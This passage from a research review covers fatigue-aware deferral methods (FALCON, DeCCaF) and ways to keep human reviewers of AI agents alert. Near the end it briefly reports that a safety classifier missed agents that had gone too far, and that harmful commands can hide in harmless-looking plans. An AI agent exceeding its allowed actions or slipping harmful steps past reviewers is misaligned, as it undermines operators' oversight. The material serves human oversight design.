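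A system that models how its operator tires can reserve the operator's attention for the cases where it helps most. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that does this for image classification. It assigns each image to the person or the AI based on the image itself and the number of cases the person has already handled.

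The simulated person improves during a short warm-up, then declines along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − m))).

Here ρ is the number of cases handled, w_peak and w_base are the best and worst accuracy, k sets how steep the decline is, and m is its midpoint. With a peak of 95%, a base of 50%, k at 0.09 and m at 100, the person is right about 94% of the time after 60 cases, 73% after 100 and 51% after 140. It may therefore be better to leave an image to the AI late in the day, even if it would have been worth sending to the person that morning.

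FALCON learns its policy by trial and error in these simulations. It earns a reward for each correct decision and must keep the person's total workload within a set range. To enforce the range, one multiplier penalizes deferral when the person has too many cases, and another rewards it when they have too few. The first plays the same role as the penalty for using the operator's minutes, but FALCON also learns how deferring to the person now affects their later accuracy.

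The table shows average accuracy over all possible divisions of work between the person and the AI. Each method was trained on the fatigue pattern it was tested on.

| Simulated person | FALCON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accuracy | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON's advantage grew from 0.8 to 5 percentage points as fatigue worsened, as it should for a method that accounts for fatigue. FALCON also beat the alternatives on three other image collections, but only by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

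No people took part in these tests, though Zhang and colleagues did try a fatigue curve based on an earlier study of mammogram readers, whose detection of cancers fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. The much larger study by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such fall in ordinary clinical work, so even a curve based on real people may not apply to another workplace. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery until the next session.

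A simpler approach is to cap each person's workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for teams of fraud analysts. One model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, and another does the same for the automatic classifier. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to get the most reliable decisions without exceeding anyone's limit. If cases were assigned one at a time, the best analyst might use up their quota on easy cases before a difficult one came up.

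DeCCaF needs only one analyst's past decision on each case, which is all that most companies have. It also gives more weight to expensive mistakes, such as approving a fraudulent account. In tests with nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It did significantly better than an earlier deferral method in five of six scenarios, but in the sixth it was no better than assigning cases at random.

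Its limits keep analysts from getting too much work, but it assumes that they never tire within those limits, so an analyst with a quota of 50 is as reliable on the last case as on the first. A quota can still be a sensible substitute when nobody has measured a fatigue curve, provided that it is low enough for analysts to stop before their accuracy starts to drop.

Neither method counts what the AI would learn from a person's answer. Both would therefore send an informative query only if the person was also the better judge of the current case. To use either method to divide all the human attention available to an agent, a designer would have to add the value of later decisions to the reward.

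### Giving learning questions their own session

The simplest remedy is to save non-urgent queries for a separate session. The example with 60 requests assumed that the reviewer recovers fully between sessions. Moving the queries to the last half-hour of a tiring day would lose most of the benefit.

The evidence for batching is encouraging but indirect. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts work in uninterrupted sessions of whatever length they choose, because accuracy improved as they settled into the task. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that came at a bad time, such as when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose. An operator interrupted in the middle of a report may dismiss a question about page layout just as quickly.

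However, *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than all at the end. A batch at each natural break may therefore work better than one long list at the end of the day. None of these studies compared mixed requests with separate learning sessions for people who supervise agents, so a company that adopts batching should measure whether its operators catch more dangers.

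Safety escalations need other remedies, which reduce their number or make each one easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes letting an operator approve a plan instead of each step, although a harmless-looking plan can still include a harmful command. The same survey found that most working systems show only the raw command on one line, which gives the operator very little information for judging it.

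Software can also check routine actions first. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a language model a short report of what changed. A report like that would probably help a person too. But automated checks also make mistakes. According to the paper, Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and they would be less tired for those reviews if they had fewer routine prompts to answer.

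Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, rotating people between tasks and planting known errors to see whether operators catch them. Planted errors would show when a particular operator starts to tire, but reviewing them takes up some of that operator's limited attention. For an operator who catches 80% of dangers, 20 planted errors would estimate that rate with a standard error of about nine percentage points. Planting all 20 in one day would use most of a daily capacity of 25, so it would be better to plant two a day for two weeks, some early in the day and some late.
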